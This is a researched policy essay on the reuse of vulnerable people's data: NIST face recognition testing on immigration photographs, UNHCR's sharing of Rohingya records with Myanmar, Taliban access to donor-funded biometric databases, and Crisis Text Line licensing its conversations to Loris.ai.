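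Choosing between versions of a product by their test scores carries little information from the photographs into the product. If a company submitted three versions a year for ten years and kept whichever scored best, the choice of one version out of 30 would carry about five bits, less than a computer normally uses to store a single letter. The detailed breakdowns add more, but even a thousand error rates would not let an engineer reconstruct anyone's face. Training extracts far more from each person's picture, because a single image can shift millions of parameters.

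A few bits of information can be worth a lot of money if a company can use them to learn what to fix. Grother and his co-authors found that several algorithms from Chinese developers did not have the usual high error rates on East Asian faces, probably because of their training data. One of these developers, Yitu, had said at a meeting that its training data included about a billion photographs of Chinese nationals. A company whose software confuses Somali faces would therefore have good reason to look for more Somali faces to train on, and the State Department's conditions do not govern where it finds them.

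Companies do return to NIST's tests with better software. Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE* describes an algorithm that rose from 289th to 178th place in matching visa photographs with border photographs. ID Tech Wire's *IDEMIA reports top placements in latest NIST face recognition tests* (2026) reports IDEMIA's claim that its new entry made over 40% fewer errors on visa images than its 2025 entry. It is unclear how much of this progress came from NIST's feedback, because new training data and better model designs would also raise the scores.

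The marketing value is much clearer. In August, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) advertised its first place in "Visa Border Identification", and Seventh Sense notes that many governments use the rankings to decide which vendors qualify. As with IrisGuard's work in Jordan, a company can profit from people's biometrics without keeping a copy of them.

### Whose photographs, and what they revealed

The 2019 study is still the best-known study to use these image sets. Grother and his co-authors ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. They used visa photographs, police mugshots, and photographs of applicants for immigration benefits and travellers crossing the border.

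The study's main comparison by region of birth used application photographs of people born in 24 countries. Each one-to-one algorithm compared about 442,000 of these with a similar number of pictures of other people, for a total of 195 billion pairs. False match rates were generally lowest for Eastern Europeans and highest for West Africans, East Africans and East Asians, and could differ between countries by a factor of up to 100. Almost every algorithm did worst on Somali faces. The study compares the East African result to protecting an account with a two-digit PIN instead of a four-digit one.

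The Somali figure for men is based on 2,632 photographs of 1,974 people, which gave 1.7 million comparisons. At the intended rate of 3 in 100,000, these should produce about 50 false matches, and a rate 100 times higher would produce about 5,000. Chance cannot explain a difference that large. The researchers also considered whether some men were in the set under two identities, which would look like false matches. They rejected this explanation because the effect persisted when they compared Somalis with Ethiopians. They did not find the cause.

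This test is relevant to refugee registration even if it included no photographs of refugees. The false match rate rose more than tenfold when the researchers compared people of the same age, sex and country instead of random strangers. A refugee camp often holds people from only one or two countries, so a vendor's figure for random pairs may be far too low there. UNHCR should check for this before it uses faces to find duplicate registrations. A few search algorithms, including IDEMIA's, showed no detectable difference between groups even in 2019, so the problem can be avoided.

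NIST's newer tests use the same kinds of pictures. The table combines the sizes NIST gives for its current age estimation test with the locations on the 2026 report card. The last column is inferred from how each group of people was photographed.

| Image set | Photographs | People | Where officials took them | Refugees or asylum seekers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa | 6.2 million | 5.7 million | US consular facilities in Mexico | Probably few |
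| Application | 1.05 million | 802,000 | Interviews at US immigration offices | Probably some |
| Border | 2.7 million | 633,000 | Border posts, by webcam | Possibly some |
| Mugshots | 1.5 million | 1.5 million | US police facilities | Only by coincidence |

The first three sets make up 87% of the photographs. *FRTE 1:1 Verification*, the company Neurotechnology's commentary on results from October 2026, confirms that the face recognition test still uses visa and border images too.

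### Are refugees in the test sets?

The visa set probably contains few refugees, because refugees resettled by the United States normally travel without a visa. NIST's *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (2019), an annex on the visa photographs, describes people of all ages, including infants, from more than 100 countries. This range is compatible with the report card's location, Mexico, because people of many nationalities can apply for visas there, though Mexicans presumably make up most of the set.

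By contrast, NIST's annex on the application set describes people in "immigrant and non-immigrant application processes", and their countries of birth include Somalia, Iraq, Ethiopia and Haiti. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024) thank "DHS Citizenship and Immigration" for allowing the use of photographs. This must be US Citizenship and Immigration Services, the part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) that decides many asylum claims and handles the applications for permanent residence that resettled refugees have to make after a year in the country.

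The tests probably include photographs of refugees, but this is unproven. Many Somalis in the United States came as refugees, so a set with almost 2,000 Somali-born men would be unlikely to contain none unless somebody had deliberately filtered them out. NIST's descriptions mention neither asylum nor refugee status, and the labels supplied with the pictures gave only sex, age and country of birth, so NIST may not know whether refugees are included. DHS could presumably find out by checking which form each person had filed.

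Officials took the application photographs inside the United States, not at UNHCR registration desks. File names in the 2019 study link the photographs to the DHS Office of Biometric Identity Management, which runs IDENT, the department's main biometric database. Unlike a tourist in the visa set, an asylum seeker photographed at an application interview is under humanitarian duress, because refusing could mean losing the claim.

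### The 2019 criticism, and the case for real photographs

In March 2019, nine months before the demographic study came out, Os Keyes, Nikki Stevens and Jacqueline Wernimont published an article in Slate attacking NIST's choice of images. They had traced the images' sources through public documents and freedom of information requests. An excerpt from the article in *Well this is Bleeping Creepy* (2019) lists exploited children, visa applicants, "especially those from Mexico", and people who had been arrested and had since died. The researchers' main complaint was that none of these people had consented. They wanted ethicists and advocates for immigrants and children to write the rules for face recognition, and they thought regulation mattered more than diverse datasets.

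According to Biometric Update's *Researchers say NIST biometric datasets include images of vulnerable individuals*, a NIST spokeswoman said that other agencies had collected the data for their own missions and that NIST had followed the rules on research with human subjects. She also said that the images from child exploitation cases had never left DHS. This addresses the worry about leaks but not the complaint about consent. The critics also pointed out that NIST releases some datasets to the public, but the 2011 letter forbids public release of visa photographs.

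A better defence is that real photographs expose bias which small samples miss. Two earlier studies of demographic effects that Grother and his co-authors review had 363 and 525 volunteers, far too few to compare 24 countries. Privacy SOS, a civil liberties blog that opposes government face surveillance, praised the NIST study and called for more audits like it. Accurate testing also matters to asylum seekers. WIRED's *The UK will scan asylum-seekers' faces for age checks* reports that the British government plans to use facial age estimation on people arriving at the border, where a mistake could put a child in an adult detention centre. It would be reckless to use the software without knowing how it performs on Afghan or Sudanese teenagers.

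This defence is convincing for the 2019 study, but it doesn't justify everything NIST does. The finding on Somali men needed fewer than 2,000 people. Recruiting 2,000 men and 2,000 women from each of the 24 countries would take 96,000 paid volunteers, which is expensive but not absurd for an industry that sells to governments. Measuring much lower error rates would need larger samples, and volunteers might differ from real applicants, so NIST would have some reason to keep using official photographs as well. It could still tell applicants about this use, leave out people seeking protection, and delete each set after a fixed number of years, none of which would have prevented the study.

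### The disputed plan for migrant children's faces

Children's faces are hard for software to recognize because they change quickly. To measure the effect of these changes, researchers need photographs of the same child at several ages, and NIST's visa set has only about 1.1 photographs per person. Researchers at Clarkson University have photographed 231 schoolchildren, all volunteers, every six months since 2016, according to Biometric Update's *DHS biometrics collected from migrant kids could solve FRT training dataset shortfalls*.

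In August 2024 MIT Technology Review reported that DHS planned to collect such data from migrant children at the border, "down to the infant". Its source was John Boyd, assistant director of the Office of Biometric Identity Management, who had asked at a conference that June whether the department would recognise a child from Panama at six if it had first met the child at four. Boyd told the magazine that his office was funding the work but that, as far as he knew, collection had not begun. DHS usually took biometrics only from people aged 14 to 79, but Boyd said some parts of the department had dropped their age limits, which had probably made the plan possible. The magazine suggested that many of the usual restrictions would not apply anyway, because the work counted as research. Boyd also said his office did not share data with commercial companies.

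Even 1% of the more than 339,000 children who arrived at the border with Mexico in 2022 would be almost 15 times as many as the Clarkson group. Ashley Gorski of the American Civil Liberties Union doubted that children and their guardians could freely consent in such an intimidating setting.

DHS then disputed the story. A spokesperson told Engadget (*US Homeland Security will reportedly collect face scans of migrant kids*) that the story was based on a presentation about theoretical uses of new technology. The spokesperson said the department did not collect facial images from children under 14 and had "no current plans to do so for either operational or research purposes".

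This is hard to reconcile with Boyd's statement that he was funding the work, and Techdirt's *DHS* notes that "no current plans" does not rule out later ones. It also cites a former border official who said that everyone at the centres he visited went through biometric collection, and that he did not recall staff separating out children. This is one man's recollection of routine processing. There is no public evidence that the ageing research took place or that any company received children's photographs for it.

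DHS has since proposed to drop the age limit on biometric collection in its ordinary work. *DHS offers "disturbing new excuses" to seize kids' biometric data, expert says* describes a draft rule that would let the department's agencies take face images, fingerprints, iris scans and voice prints from children under 14. The department's stated reasons include fighting trafficking and identifying children who cross the border alone. If DHS adopted the rule and photographed the same children more than once, it would acquire the kind of data that Boyd had described, although the rule itself would not set up research on ageing.

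## 2015–2022: aid agencies write data protection rules, and refugees' records reach governments

UNHCR has legal immunity, so it is bound mostly by its own rules. The State Department, by contrast, had to argue that a US statute allowed NIST to test software on visa photographs. UNHCR's main rules are in its *Policy on the Protection of Personal Data of Persons of Concern* (May 2015), which covers refugees, asylum-seekers and others the agency helps. The *General Policy on Personal Data Protection and Privacy* (2022) extended the framework to staff, donors and suppliers and added a complaints procedure, but the 2015 policy still applies to refugees.

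Some other organisations were warier of biometrics. The charity Oxfam barred itself from using them in 2015 while it studied the risks. It then commissioned The Engine Room to investigate, according to Biometric Update's *Oxfam approves policy to use biometrics in humanitarian programs*. The Engine Room found that agencies had not measured the fraud that biometrics were supposed to reduce, so it was practically impossible to judge whether the scans were necessary. In 2021, Oxfam replaced the pause with a policy on using biometrics. It supplements Oxfam's *Responsible Program Data Policy* (2015), which covers all the data Oxfam's programmes collect. Oxfam GB (2025), the British branch, has since updated its own data protection rules and still lists the biometrics policy among them.

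The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) helps people caught in armed conflicts. In August 2019, it adopted a policy with the strictest rules of the three organisations (ICRC, 2019).

### The rules compared

| | UNHCR, 2015 | UNHCR, 2022 | Oxfam | ICRC, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | One of four possible grounds | One of six possible grounds | Normally required, and refusing carries no penalty | Not a ground, but nobody has to give biometrics to get help |
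| Purpose | No use incompatible with the original purpose | The same, but archiving and research count as compatible | Only the original purpose | Seven approved uses; other compatible humanitarian uses need permission |
| Retention | UNHCR keeps case files permanently | As long as necessary, with broad exceptions | Oxfam GB deletes data it no longer needs, unless the law requires otherwise | Deletion after use, with almost no archiving |
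| Sharing | Allowed if the recipient gives comparable protection | Allowed if the recipient gives adequate protection | Only with people Oxfam has authorised | With governments, only if five conditions hold |
| Enforcement | Internal data protection officer and inspector general | A committee advises and the High Commissioner decides | Oxfam GB answers to the UK's data regulator | Internal office, with review by a commission |

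UNHCR relies on consent less than its guidance to interviewers suggests. Under the 2015 policy, staff may also process data to carry out UNHCR's mandate, which covers most of what the agency does. The 2022 policy added other grounds, including an "overriding legitimate interest" of UNHCR's own. UNHCR can therefore sometimes process a refugee's data even if the refugee refuses.

Instead of relying on consent, the ICRC justifies its biometric work by the public interest in identifying missing people and human remains, and by its own legitimate interest in, for example, checking who has received aid. If someone objects to giving biometrics, the ICRC must provide the service without them. This is more useful to a hungry person than a consent form, because it lets her get food without the scan.

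The purpose rules differ mainly in who decides whether a new use is compatible with the original purpose. The ICRC's seven approved uses include putting ink fingerprints on travel documents for people without papers and matching photographs of missing people. Staff who want to use the data for another humanitarian purpose have to show the ICRC's data protection office how the new purpose fits the original one, using criteria close to the GDPR's. In its 2022 policy, UNHCR instead declared whole categories of use compatible in advance, including "statistical or scientific research".

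The organisations disagree most about retention. UNHCR treats every individual case file, open or closed, as a permanent record. This can help refugees, who may need to prove decades later who their parents were or that they ever had protection, but the file will also still exist when a government changes. Under the 2015 policy's one emergency provision, staff should move the files if security deteriorates badly or, as a last resort, destroy them. The ICRC forbids archiving biometrics, except under agreements in which it acts as a neutral intermediary and the people concerned have consented.

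The ICRC will not give biometrics to a government unless all of these conditions hold:

- The transfer is in the vital interest of the person concerned or someone else.
- The authority needs the data to meet a humanitarian obligation.
- The person knows about the planned transfer and does not object, unless the purpose is to find a missing person or identify remains.
- An impact assessment, done beforehand, has not found risks that outweigh the benefits.
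- The recipient promises in writing to use the data only for the stated humanitarian purpose.

The ICRC had reason to be careful, because states had already pressed humanitarian organisations to disclose biometric data, according to an ICRC blog post. Staff must also judge in advance whether the ICRC's partners and suppliers could resist such a demand. The ICRC ruled out central biometric databases in the short term, according to Hayes and Marelli's (2023) account of the decision. People who receive aid can carry their biometrics on a card instead. This strictness is easier for the ICRC than for UNHCR, which often registers refugees together with host governments and also shares resettlement candidates' data with the United States.

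Enforcement is the weakest part of UNHCR's rules. Since the 2022 policy, a refugee whose complaint fails can take it to a review committee with at least one outside member. The committee can only make a recommendation to the High Commissioner, who runs UNHCR and appoints the committee's members. If the complaint succeeds, the refugee can get information, a copy of their data, a correction, deletion, a halt to the processing or a written apology. UNHCR rules out financial compensation and cannot be required to make a public statement.

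### Registering the Rohingya

Myanmar effectively denies citizenship to the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim ethnic group. Between 2016 and 2021, more than 800,000 Rohingya fled or were driven to Bangladesh. Human Rights Watch's *UN Shared Rohingya Data Without Informed Consent* (2021) describes the abuses they escaped as crimes against humanity and acts of genocide.

In November 2017 Bangladesh and Myanmar agreed that Bangladesh would list refugees to send back and Myanmar would check whether they were eligible to return. But Bangladesh's own registration that year had not recorded enough about families and places of origin for these checks. The two governments also agreed that they could use data from UN agencies for reference. UNHCR signed a data-sharing agreement with Bangladesh in January 2018, and the two began registering refugees together in June.

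Staff took fingerprints, iris scans and photographs, and asked about family, place of origin and relatives abroad. UNHCR passed much of this to Bangladesh, which gave everyone over 12 an identity document called a Smart Card. Refugees needed it for food, health care and other essential services. The card also offered some protection, because UNHCR had persuaded Bangladesh to include a written commitment that nobody should force its holder to return to Myanmar.

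Some refugees suspected from the start that their data would reach Myanmar. That September, a UNHCR registration officer told listeners to a Rohingya radio show that the card was not associated with repatriation. The officer said that Bangladesh would tell Myanmar who people were and which village they came from, but did not explain that this was to check their eligibility to return, or that Bangladesh would also send their photographs and thumbprints. In November, after protests in the camps, a UNHCR official told Reuters that the exercise was "not linked to repatriation". UNHCR later complained that Reuters had quoted the official selectively.

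From September 2020 to March 2021, Human Rights Watch interviewed 24 refugees about their registration, as well as 20 aid workers, analysts, activists, journalists and lawyers. Of the refugees, 23 said staff had told them to register for the Smart Card and had not mentioned sharing data with Myanmar. Three were told afterwards that their data might be used for repatriation. The one man who remembered being asked for permission said he felt unable to refuse because he needed the card.

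At the end of each interview, staff printed a receipt in English only. A "yes" or "no" box near the top showed whether Myanmar could receive the data. One man read his receipt on the way back to his tent and found "yes" ticked, although he said nobody had asked him. Only three of the 24 could read English, so most could not have caught such a mistake.

By early 2021 Bangladesh had sent Myanmar the names of at least 830,000 refugees. Bangladesh's foreign minister said the lists contained everything the government had on each person, including biometrics. UNHCR told Human Rights Watch that it had played no part in compiling them, but confirmed that from 2019 the lists used data from the joint registration, in "analog" form such as non-digital images of thumbprints. Myanmar reportedly cleared about 42,000 of the refugees, or 5%, to return.

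Of the refugees interviewed, 21 later learned that they were among those cleared, and all of them went into hiding in other camps. One said that security forces had threatened to bulldoze his family's hut if they did not go back. Another had also appeared on a Myanmar government list of suspected members of an armed group, and feared that his clearance was a trap. When Human Rights Watch published its findings, Bangladesh had not forced any Rohingya in the camps to return. UNHCR said that its monitoring had found no harm from the data sharing, but this is a narrow definition of harm if it excludes families who abandon their shelters in fear.

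### UNHCR's reply, and what 24 interviews can show

UNHCR responded the day the findings came out, in its *Statement on refugee registration and data collection in Bangladesh* (2021). The agency said that staff had counselled refugees individually in their own languages and asked them about Myanmar separately from aid. It said each family had confirmed its consent at least twice before signing, and that families who refused got the same help as everyone else.

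UNHCR described signatures on a consent form, but 23 of the 24 refugees said they had signed no form and had only answered questions from someone typing into a computer. The receipt shows that UNHCR's system included the question, but not that staff asked it. UNHCR had also conceded to Human Rights Watch that a fuller explanation might have helped some refugees understand.

Twenty-four people are too few to measure how often staff failed to ask, but their accounts can still be evidence against the claim that staff always asked. If staff had properly asked half of all refugees, the chance of finding at most one of those refugees in a random sample of 24 would be about 1.5 in a million.

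The sample was not random, though. Myanmar had cleared 21 of the 24, compared with 5% of the names it received. The interviews also took place about two years after most people registered, and by then they had reason to be angry. Still, lists based on UNHCR's data should have included only people who had said yes to the question. Human Rights Watch found 12 people on such lists, and at most one of them remembered being asked. That is hard to explain if counselling was as thorough as UNHCR described.

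UNHCR said the vast majority consented, but did not give the number who refused. UNHCR (2021) counted 854,024 refugees under the joint registration in June of that year, only about 3% more than the number of names Bangladesh had already submitted. If Bangladesh left out everyone who refused, that gap is a rough upper limit on refusals. The comparison ignores births and deaths, and the 2018 lists did not come from UNHCR's data. It suggests that either very few people refused, even though some in the camps had protested against this use of their data, or Bangladesh sent the names of people who had refused. Staff who ticked "yes" without asking would also produce numbers like these.

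UNHCR's best argument is that a record of their former homes could one day help Rohingya exercise their right to return to Myanmar, since most have no documents to prove that they come from there. Many told both UNHCR and Human Rights Watch that they wanted to go back if it became safe. This is a good reason for UNHCR to collect and keep the information, but it does not explain why Myanmar needed it while UNHCR itself considered returns unsafe. Human Rights Watch recommended sharing a person's data with the country of origin only after that person had confirmed they wanted to return, which would have protected the same right.

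### Where the safeguards failed

| Step | Safeguard in UNHCR's rules | What happened | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the January 2018 agreement | Full data protection impact assessment | UNHCR made several lesser risk assessments | UNHCR confirmed this |
| Public information, late 2018 | Explain the purpose and who will receive the data | Officials gave conflicting accounts of the link to repatriation | Radio and press statements |
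| Interview | Free and informed consent | 23 of 24 refugees said staff did not mention sharing with Myanmar | Refugees' accounts, which UNHCR disputes |
| Receipt | Information in a language the person understands | Staff gave out receipts in English only | Human Rights Watch saw the receipt |
| Transfer to Myanmar | No incompatible use, and no case information to the country of origin | Bangladesh sent at least 830,000 names | Bangladeshi officials; UNHCR confirmed the use of its data from 2019 |
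| Afterwards | A chance to object | 21 refugees learned they were on the lists only after Myanmar had cleared them | Refugees' accounts |

The missing impact assessment may have mattered most, because it came first. A proper one would have had to consider that Bangladesh had forced Rohingya back to Myanmar in the 1970s and 1990s. UNHCR's description of its risk assessments covers consent, security and the right to return, but not this history. A former senior UNHCR staff member told Human Rights Watch that the agency generally does not carry out these assessments and has no procedures for enforcing the policy.

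The consent question was also badly timed, because it came in the same interview that gave people access to food. UNHCR's handbook on voluntary repatriation warns staff never to link registration for aid directly with registration for return, because refugees may think they need one to get the other. UNHCR replied that this rule did not apply because it was only helping to check who was eligible to return, not registering anyone for return, but refugees in the interview could hardly have been expected to see the difference.

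The purpose limitation rule failed less obviously, because it protects people only if the purposes they hear are the ones in the agreements. The agreements between the governments and UNHCR anticipated the use of registration data for repatriation checks, so on paper this was one of the purposes. But most of the people interviewed believed they were registering for a card and a headcount.

Bangladesh's role as an intermediary weakened the rules further. UNHCR's guidelines say that it should not give information on individual cases to the authorities of a refugee's country of origin, but UNHCR gave the data to Bangladesh, which gave it to Myanmar. UNHCR says the protections it considered included a requirement for its "prior written authorization to disclose". If the agreement included that requirement, either UNHCR authorised the transfers or Bangladesh made them without permission. Outsiders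 cannot check the agreement, because UNHCR said it could not release it without Bangladesh's approval, and Bangladesh had not answered Human Rights Watch's request for a copy.

The ICRC's conditions would probably have blocked the transfer. Giving Myanmar this data in 2019 does not seem to have served a refugee's vital interest, and people who did not know about the plan could not have objected to it. UNHCR's newer policy might not have blocked it, because the policy requires UNHCR to tell people which third parties will receive their data but still lets the agency share it with a government under arrangements it considers adequate. A refugee could now ask UNHCR to delete her record, but that would not delete Myanmar's copy.

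### Afghanistan: when a new government inherits the database

The Taliban took power in Afghanistan in August 2021 and gained access to people's data in several systems that foreign donors had paid for. The Ada Lovelace Institute article describes what is known about these systems.

The best-documented system was the US military's Automated Biometric Identification System (ABIS), which the Department of Defense started in 2004 as a central store for biometrics collected by American officers and other US staff. It held records on detainees and others whom the United States considered a security concern, but also on people who had applied for work on American bases in Iraq and Afghanistan or had jobs on US-funded projects. The Taliban obtained some of the portable devices that held ABIS data, but this does not mean they obtained the whole central database.

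In December 2022 German researchers bought several of these devices on eBay and found the unencrypted records of 2,632 Afghans and Iraqis. Encryption with a key that only US forces held would have protected these people even if nobody had wiped the devices.

The Taliban also gained access to other databases for digital identity checks and payroll, which donors including the United States, UN agencies and the World Bank had funded or helped build. Some were built for the former Afghan government. The article does not name the payroll systems or the companies behind them. A payroll is particularly dangerous in this situation because it lists police officers and soldiers, whom the Taliban might want to find.

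None of these is known to have been an aid agency's list of the people it fed or sheltered, though UN agencies helped pay for some of the state systems. An Afghan police officer who gave a fingerprint to get paid was not acting out of humanitarian need in the usual sense, but may well have lost the job by refusing.

According to the article, Taliban officials at checkpoints and in offices can now use the equipment to identify former government workers immediately, though it does not document any arrest that began with a scan. The danger is still serious because the Taliban have targeted people for their links to the old government and its allies, and could find them by comparing scans against the data.

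Purpose and retention rules offer little protection in this situation. The Taliban did not need approval to use records collected for paying soldiers to hunt them. A retention limit works only while the organisation that set it still controls the machines, so it has to delete the records before the handover. UNHCR recognises this problem in its emergency clause on destroying files, but the clause is hard to reconcile with its rule that case files are permanent. Staff in a city about to fall would have to decide quickly to destroy records that they had always been told to keep.

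Keeping less data is safer than relying on that decision. An organisation with careful rules can still lose the data it keeps. In January 2022 hackers broke into an ICRC system that held personal data on more than half a million people, although the ICRC had invested heavily in security.

### Could a supplier train AI under these rules?

The Rohingya and Afghan cases both involve governments, and neither shows that anyone trained a commercial AI system on the records. But the protections could fail in the same ways whoever receives the data. In Bangladesh, consent failed at registration, and purpose limits failed when the data went on to Myanmar. In Afghanistan, deletion failed when the Taliban took control of the machines. A company could receive data through a similar chain, with recorded consent that the person never gave, or could acquire it by buying another company.

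UNHCR's two policies and the ICRC's do not mention training AI or developing commercial products. According to Biometric Update's summary, Oxfam's 2021 policy requires Oxfam to consider that someone might reuse biometric data, but the summary does not mention AI either. Whether a supplier may train AI on refugees' data therefore depends on more general clauses.

The ICRC's rules are the strictest. An outside company may act only on the ICRC's instructions and may not use the data for anything else without explicit authorisation. It must delete the data when the job is finished, and there must be a procedure for verifying the deletion. The ICRC must also record each transfer, including the recipient, date, purpose and limits on use. Under these rules, a company could train its own product on the data only if the ICRC agreed, and the ICRC could agree only if it judged the training to be a compatible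 humanitarian purpose.

UNHCR's 2022 policy also requires suppliers to process data only on its instructions, so a supplier that trained a product on refugees' iris scans without permission would be in breach. However, the policy gives UNHCR some room to permit such training, because it counts scientific research as compatible with any purpose for which data was originally collected and does not define "scientific research". If a supplier proposed a joint study on making iris recognition work better for elderly refugees, UNHCR could plausibly approve it as research, and the supplier might then use the improved algorithm in its other products.

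Another gap is that UNHCR's policies do not cover anonymous data. Under the 2022 definition, data counts as anonymous only if nobody can identify the people in it by any means reasonably likely to be used. Iris images with the names removed should not qualify, since anyone with another scan of the same eye could find the match. Interview notes would be harder to judge, because removing names and villages might or might not hide who was speaking. Under Oxfam GB's more cautious rule, staff should assume that complex, sensitive datasets cannot be anonymised. That seems the better starting point for AI, because developers of language models would want large sets of detailed personal accounts.

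UNHCR's 2022 policy comes closest to addressing AI in its restriction on automated decisions. UNHCR may not let software alone make a decision that seriously harms someone's interests, unless the person consents, a contract with them requires it, or UN rules explicitly authorise it. This could protect a refugee from having her aid cut off by software, but it does not govern what engineers do with her data beforehand.

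Other rules have mostly tightened security and the duties of partners. Oxfam GB requires written contracts and checks on suppliers before they handle personal data. UNHCR's data protection baseline covers the partners it funds, but not commercial suppliers or UNHCR itself. The International Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement (2024) reported on its members' progress since a 2022 resolution on safeguarding humanitarian data, which led towards a proposed resolution on protecting civilians from digital operations in war. An organisation that works in war zones can more easily overlook a supplier that has a valid contract and could use the data to improve its product than the threat from hackers and armies.

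UNHCR has to review its 2022 policy by the end of 2027. It could use the review to forbid suppliers from training or tuning their own products on refugees' data, and to say whether "scientific research" includes commercial development.

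## 2016–2022: a suicide helpline licenses its conversations to an AI company

Aid agencies' rules are ambiguous about whether a supplier may train AI on refugees' records, but Crisis Text Line, an American nonprofit, expressly allowed a company to build software from its conversations with people in distress. Its volunteers reply by text message, free and at any hour, to people who are suicidal, hurting themselves or in some other crisis. In January 2018 it licensed transcripts of these conversations, with names and other direct identifiers removed, to Loris.ai, a for-profit company it had founded. Loris wanted them to develop products to sell to businesses.

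People who text a helpline while considering suicide can end the conversation at any time, but they are in no position to negotiate how their data is used. They are therefore under humanitarian duress, even in a rich country with working courts.

### From "never ever ever" to a licence

In February 2016 Crisis Text Line invited university researchers to apply for access to its conversations and promised on its website never to share them for commercial use. It answered a question about selling the data with "Nope. Heck no." and "Never ever ever." In *Commentary on "Protecting User Privacy and Rights in Academic Data-Sharing Partnerships"* (2024), Timothy Reierson, a former volunteer whose own messages are in the data, used archived web pages, emails and public records to date most of what followed.

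| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2016 | Crisis Text Line promises no commercial use |
| By 29 July 2017 | The promise has gone from the website, and applications from researchers have closed |
| 3 August 2017 | Crisis Text Line tells its data ethics committee that the research programme will end |
| 16 November 2017 | Loris.ai comes into existence as a company |
| 10 January 2018 | Loris receives its licence to the transcripts |
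| March 2018 | Loris offers a test version of its software |
| Early 2020 | Loris last has access to the data, according to Crisis Text Line |
| 28 January 2022 | Politico reports on the arrangement |
| 31 January 2022 | Crisis Text Line ends it |

Few texters are likely to have read the promise, since it was on a page for researchers. But the licence covered people who had texted long before anyone proposed a commercial use. *Protecting User Privacy and Rights in Academic Data-Sharing Partnerships* (Pisani, Kanuri and colleagues, 2019) reports 1.7 million conversations with 845,545 people between August 2013 and January 2018, the month of the licence. When Loris launched, GantNews reported that its software was "built on data collected from more than 60 million messages". Crisis Text Line's later figures average about 30 messages per conversation, so 60 million messages would be roughly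 everything it had. If GantNews had the number right, most of Loris's initial data came from people who texted before the company existed.

Pisani and colleagues, several of whom worked for or advised Crisis Text Line, attribute the end of the research programme to its cost. The pilot cost about $900,000, and hosting data for a single team cost about $500 a month. Cost is a plausible reason for ending the programme, but it doesn't explain why the ban on commercial use disappeared as well. Reierson has called for Crisis Text Line to release the documents that would show when the commercial plan began.

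Crisis Text Line announced the company publicly in a launch post, *What is Loris.ai?* The nonprofit said that it was the majority shareholder ("We literally own it") and that both organisations had the same founder and chief executive, Nancy Lublin. It presented Loris as a way to keep the service growing without relying entirely on donors. According to Silicon Republic, Politico found that Loris had also pledged to share some of its revenue in return for the data.

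### What Loris received, and what it sold

Loris received access to the scrubbed transcripts and the lessons Crisis Text Line had learned from training thousands of volunteers. It first planned to teach office workers to handle difficult conversations, then moved into customer service. In April 2021, Loris announced the official launch of software that analyzes a customer's mood during a chat and drafts replies for the employee (Loris, 2021). Its clients included the taxi app Lyft, according to Jewish Business News' *Jeff Weiner Executive Chairman of LinkedIn Funds Israeli Startup Loris AI* (2021). Vice's *Crisis Text Line and the Silicon Valleyfication of Everything* quotes Loris's pitch that it could "boost empathy AND bottom line".

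Conversations with suicidal people could shape a product like this in several ways, such as by helping to train software that recognises upset customers. Crisis Text Line's volunteers fill in a survey after each conversation, noting what the trouble was, and these notes can serve as labels. A developer would give a model the messages, have it predict the labels, and adjust its parameters when it gets one wrong. After many thousands of examples, the model would learn to recognise the wording of distress, some of which presumably also appears in messages from upset customers.

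To train a model to draft replies, a developer also needs the volunteers' messages, which may be more valuable for this purpose than the texters'. The developer can match each texter's message with the volunteer's reply and what the texter wrote next, then train the model to prefer replies after which people calmed down.

A company can also learn from the transcripts without training a model, by having an analyst look for phrases that work and write them into a guide. Crisis Text Line was already doing something between these two approaches. *Crisis Text Line and Loris.ai Controversy Highlights the Complexity of Informed Consent* (Eysenbach, 2025) quotes a 2015 talk in which Lublin said that a text containing "numbs" and "sleeve" was a 99% match for cutting. The software would then show the volunteer a question to ask. Loris later sold something quite similar for customer service agents.

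### Did Loris train AI on the texts?

The evidence is stronger here than in any of the refugee cases. danah boyd, a technology researcher and founding member of Crisis Text Line's board, voted for the arrangement. She writes in *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective* (2022) that the arrangement gave Loris access to scrubbed data "solely to build models for training". She means training people, but the stated purpose of the access was to build models. Eysenbach, the editor of the journal that published the 2019 paper, also writes that Crisis Text Line licensed the data to train AI for customer service.

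Loris did use its access. In *An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service* (2022), Crisis Text Line said that Loris had not accessed any data since the beginning of 2020, and asked Loris to delete the data it had received. The privacy group EPIC (2022) cites Crisis Text Line's assurance that access took place in a secure environment that Crisis Text Line controlled. If Loris had worked only inside that environment, it should have had little to delete. Loris would also have had to take any model trained there out of the environment before using it in a product.

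However, nobody has published training records, and "built on" in a launch report could mean that analysts studied the conversations as easily as that a model was trained on them. Loris very likely trained at least some early models on crisis conversations. It is an inference that the product it launched in 2021, more than a year after its last reported access, contained anything learned from them.

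Loris has since described a different source of data. Its Wellfound profile, *Loris.ai*, refers to millions of anonymised messages between businesses and their customers, and its own *The AI Platform for Better Customer Experience Decisions* advertises models trained on hundreds of millions of customer service interactions. Even 3 million crisis conversations would be less than 1% of a dataset that also held 400 million customer conversations. But early data can have disproportionate influence, because developers use it to choose categories, label later examples and decide what a good reply looks like.

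### Consent by link

Every conversation began with a link to the terms of service. Pisani and colleagues quote a passage from these terms that described a formal process for sharing conversations with researchers "at universities and other institutions", typically when the results would help texters. Reierson points out that the terms also gave Crisis Text Line broad control of the data for any purpose. A lawyer could perhaps interpret the terms as allowing it to share data with a software company, but a texter who did read them would more likely have expected the data to go to academic researchers.

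boyd never believed that texters read them. "A ToS is not consent," she writes, and she advised colleagues to assume that nobody in crisis would open the link. She still thought some uses were right without consent. Crisis Text Line used old conversations to train new volunteers, for instance, and to work out which incoming texters were in most danger when there were too few volunteers to answer everyone. In her view it would have been unethical not to learn from the data in this way.

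This argument works well for triage. A texter waiting for an answer benefits from what earlier texters wrote, and would probably agree to help the next person on the same terms. The argument gets weaker the less the beneficiary has to do with the helpline, and a food delivery company's complaints department has very little to do with it. WIRED's *The Real Harm of Crisis Text Line's Data Sharing* asks readers to imagine texting for help and being told that the conversation will help a for-profit subsidiary build a customer support tool. Some people would surely stop texting, which suggests that they found the link acceptable only because they did not know what it led to.

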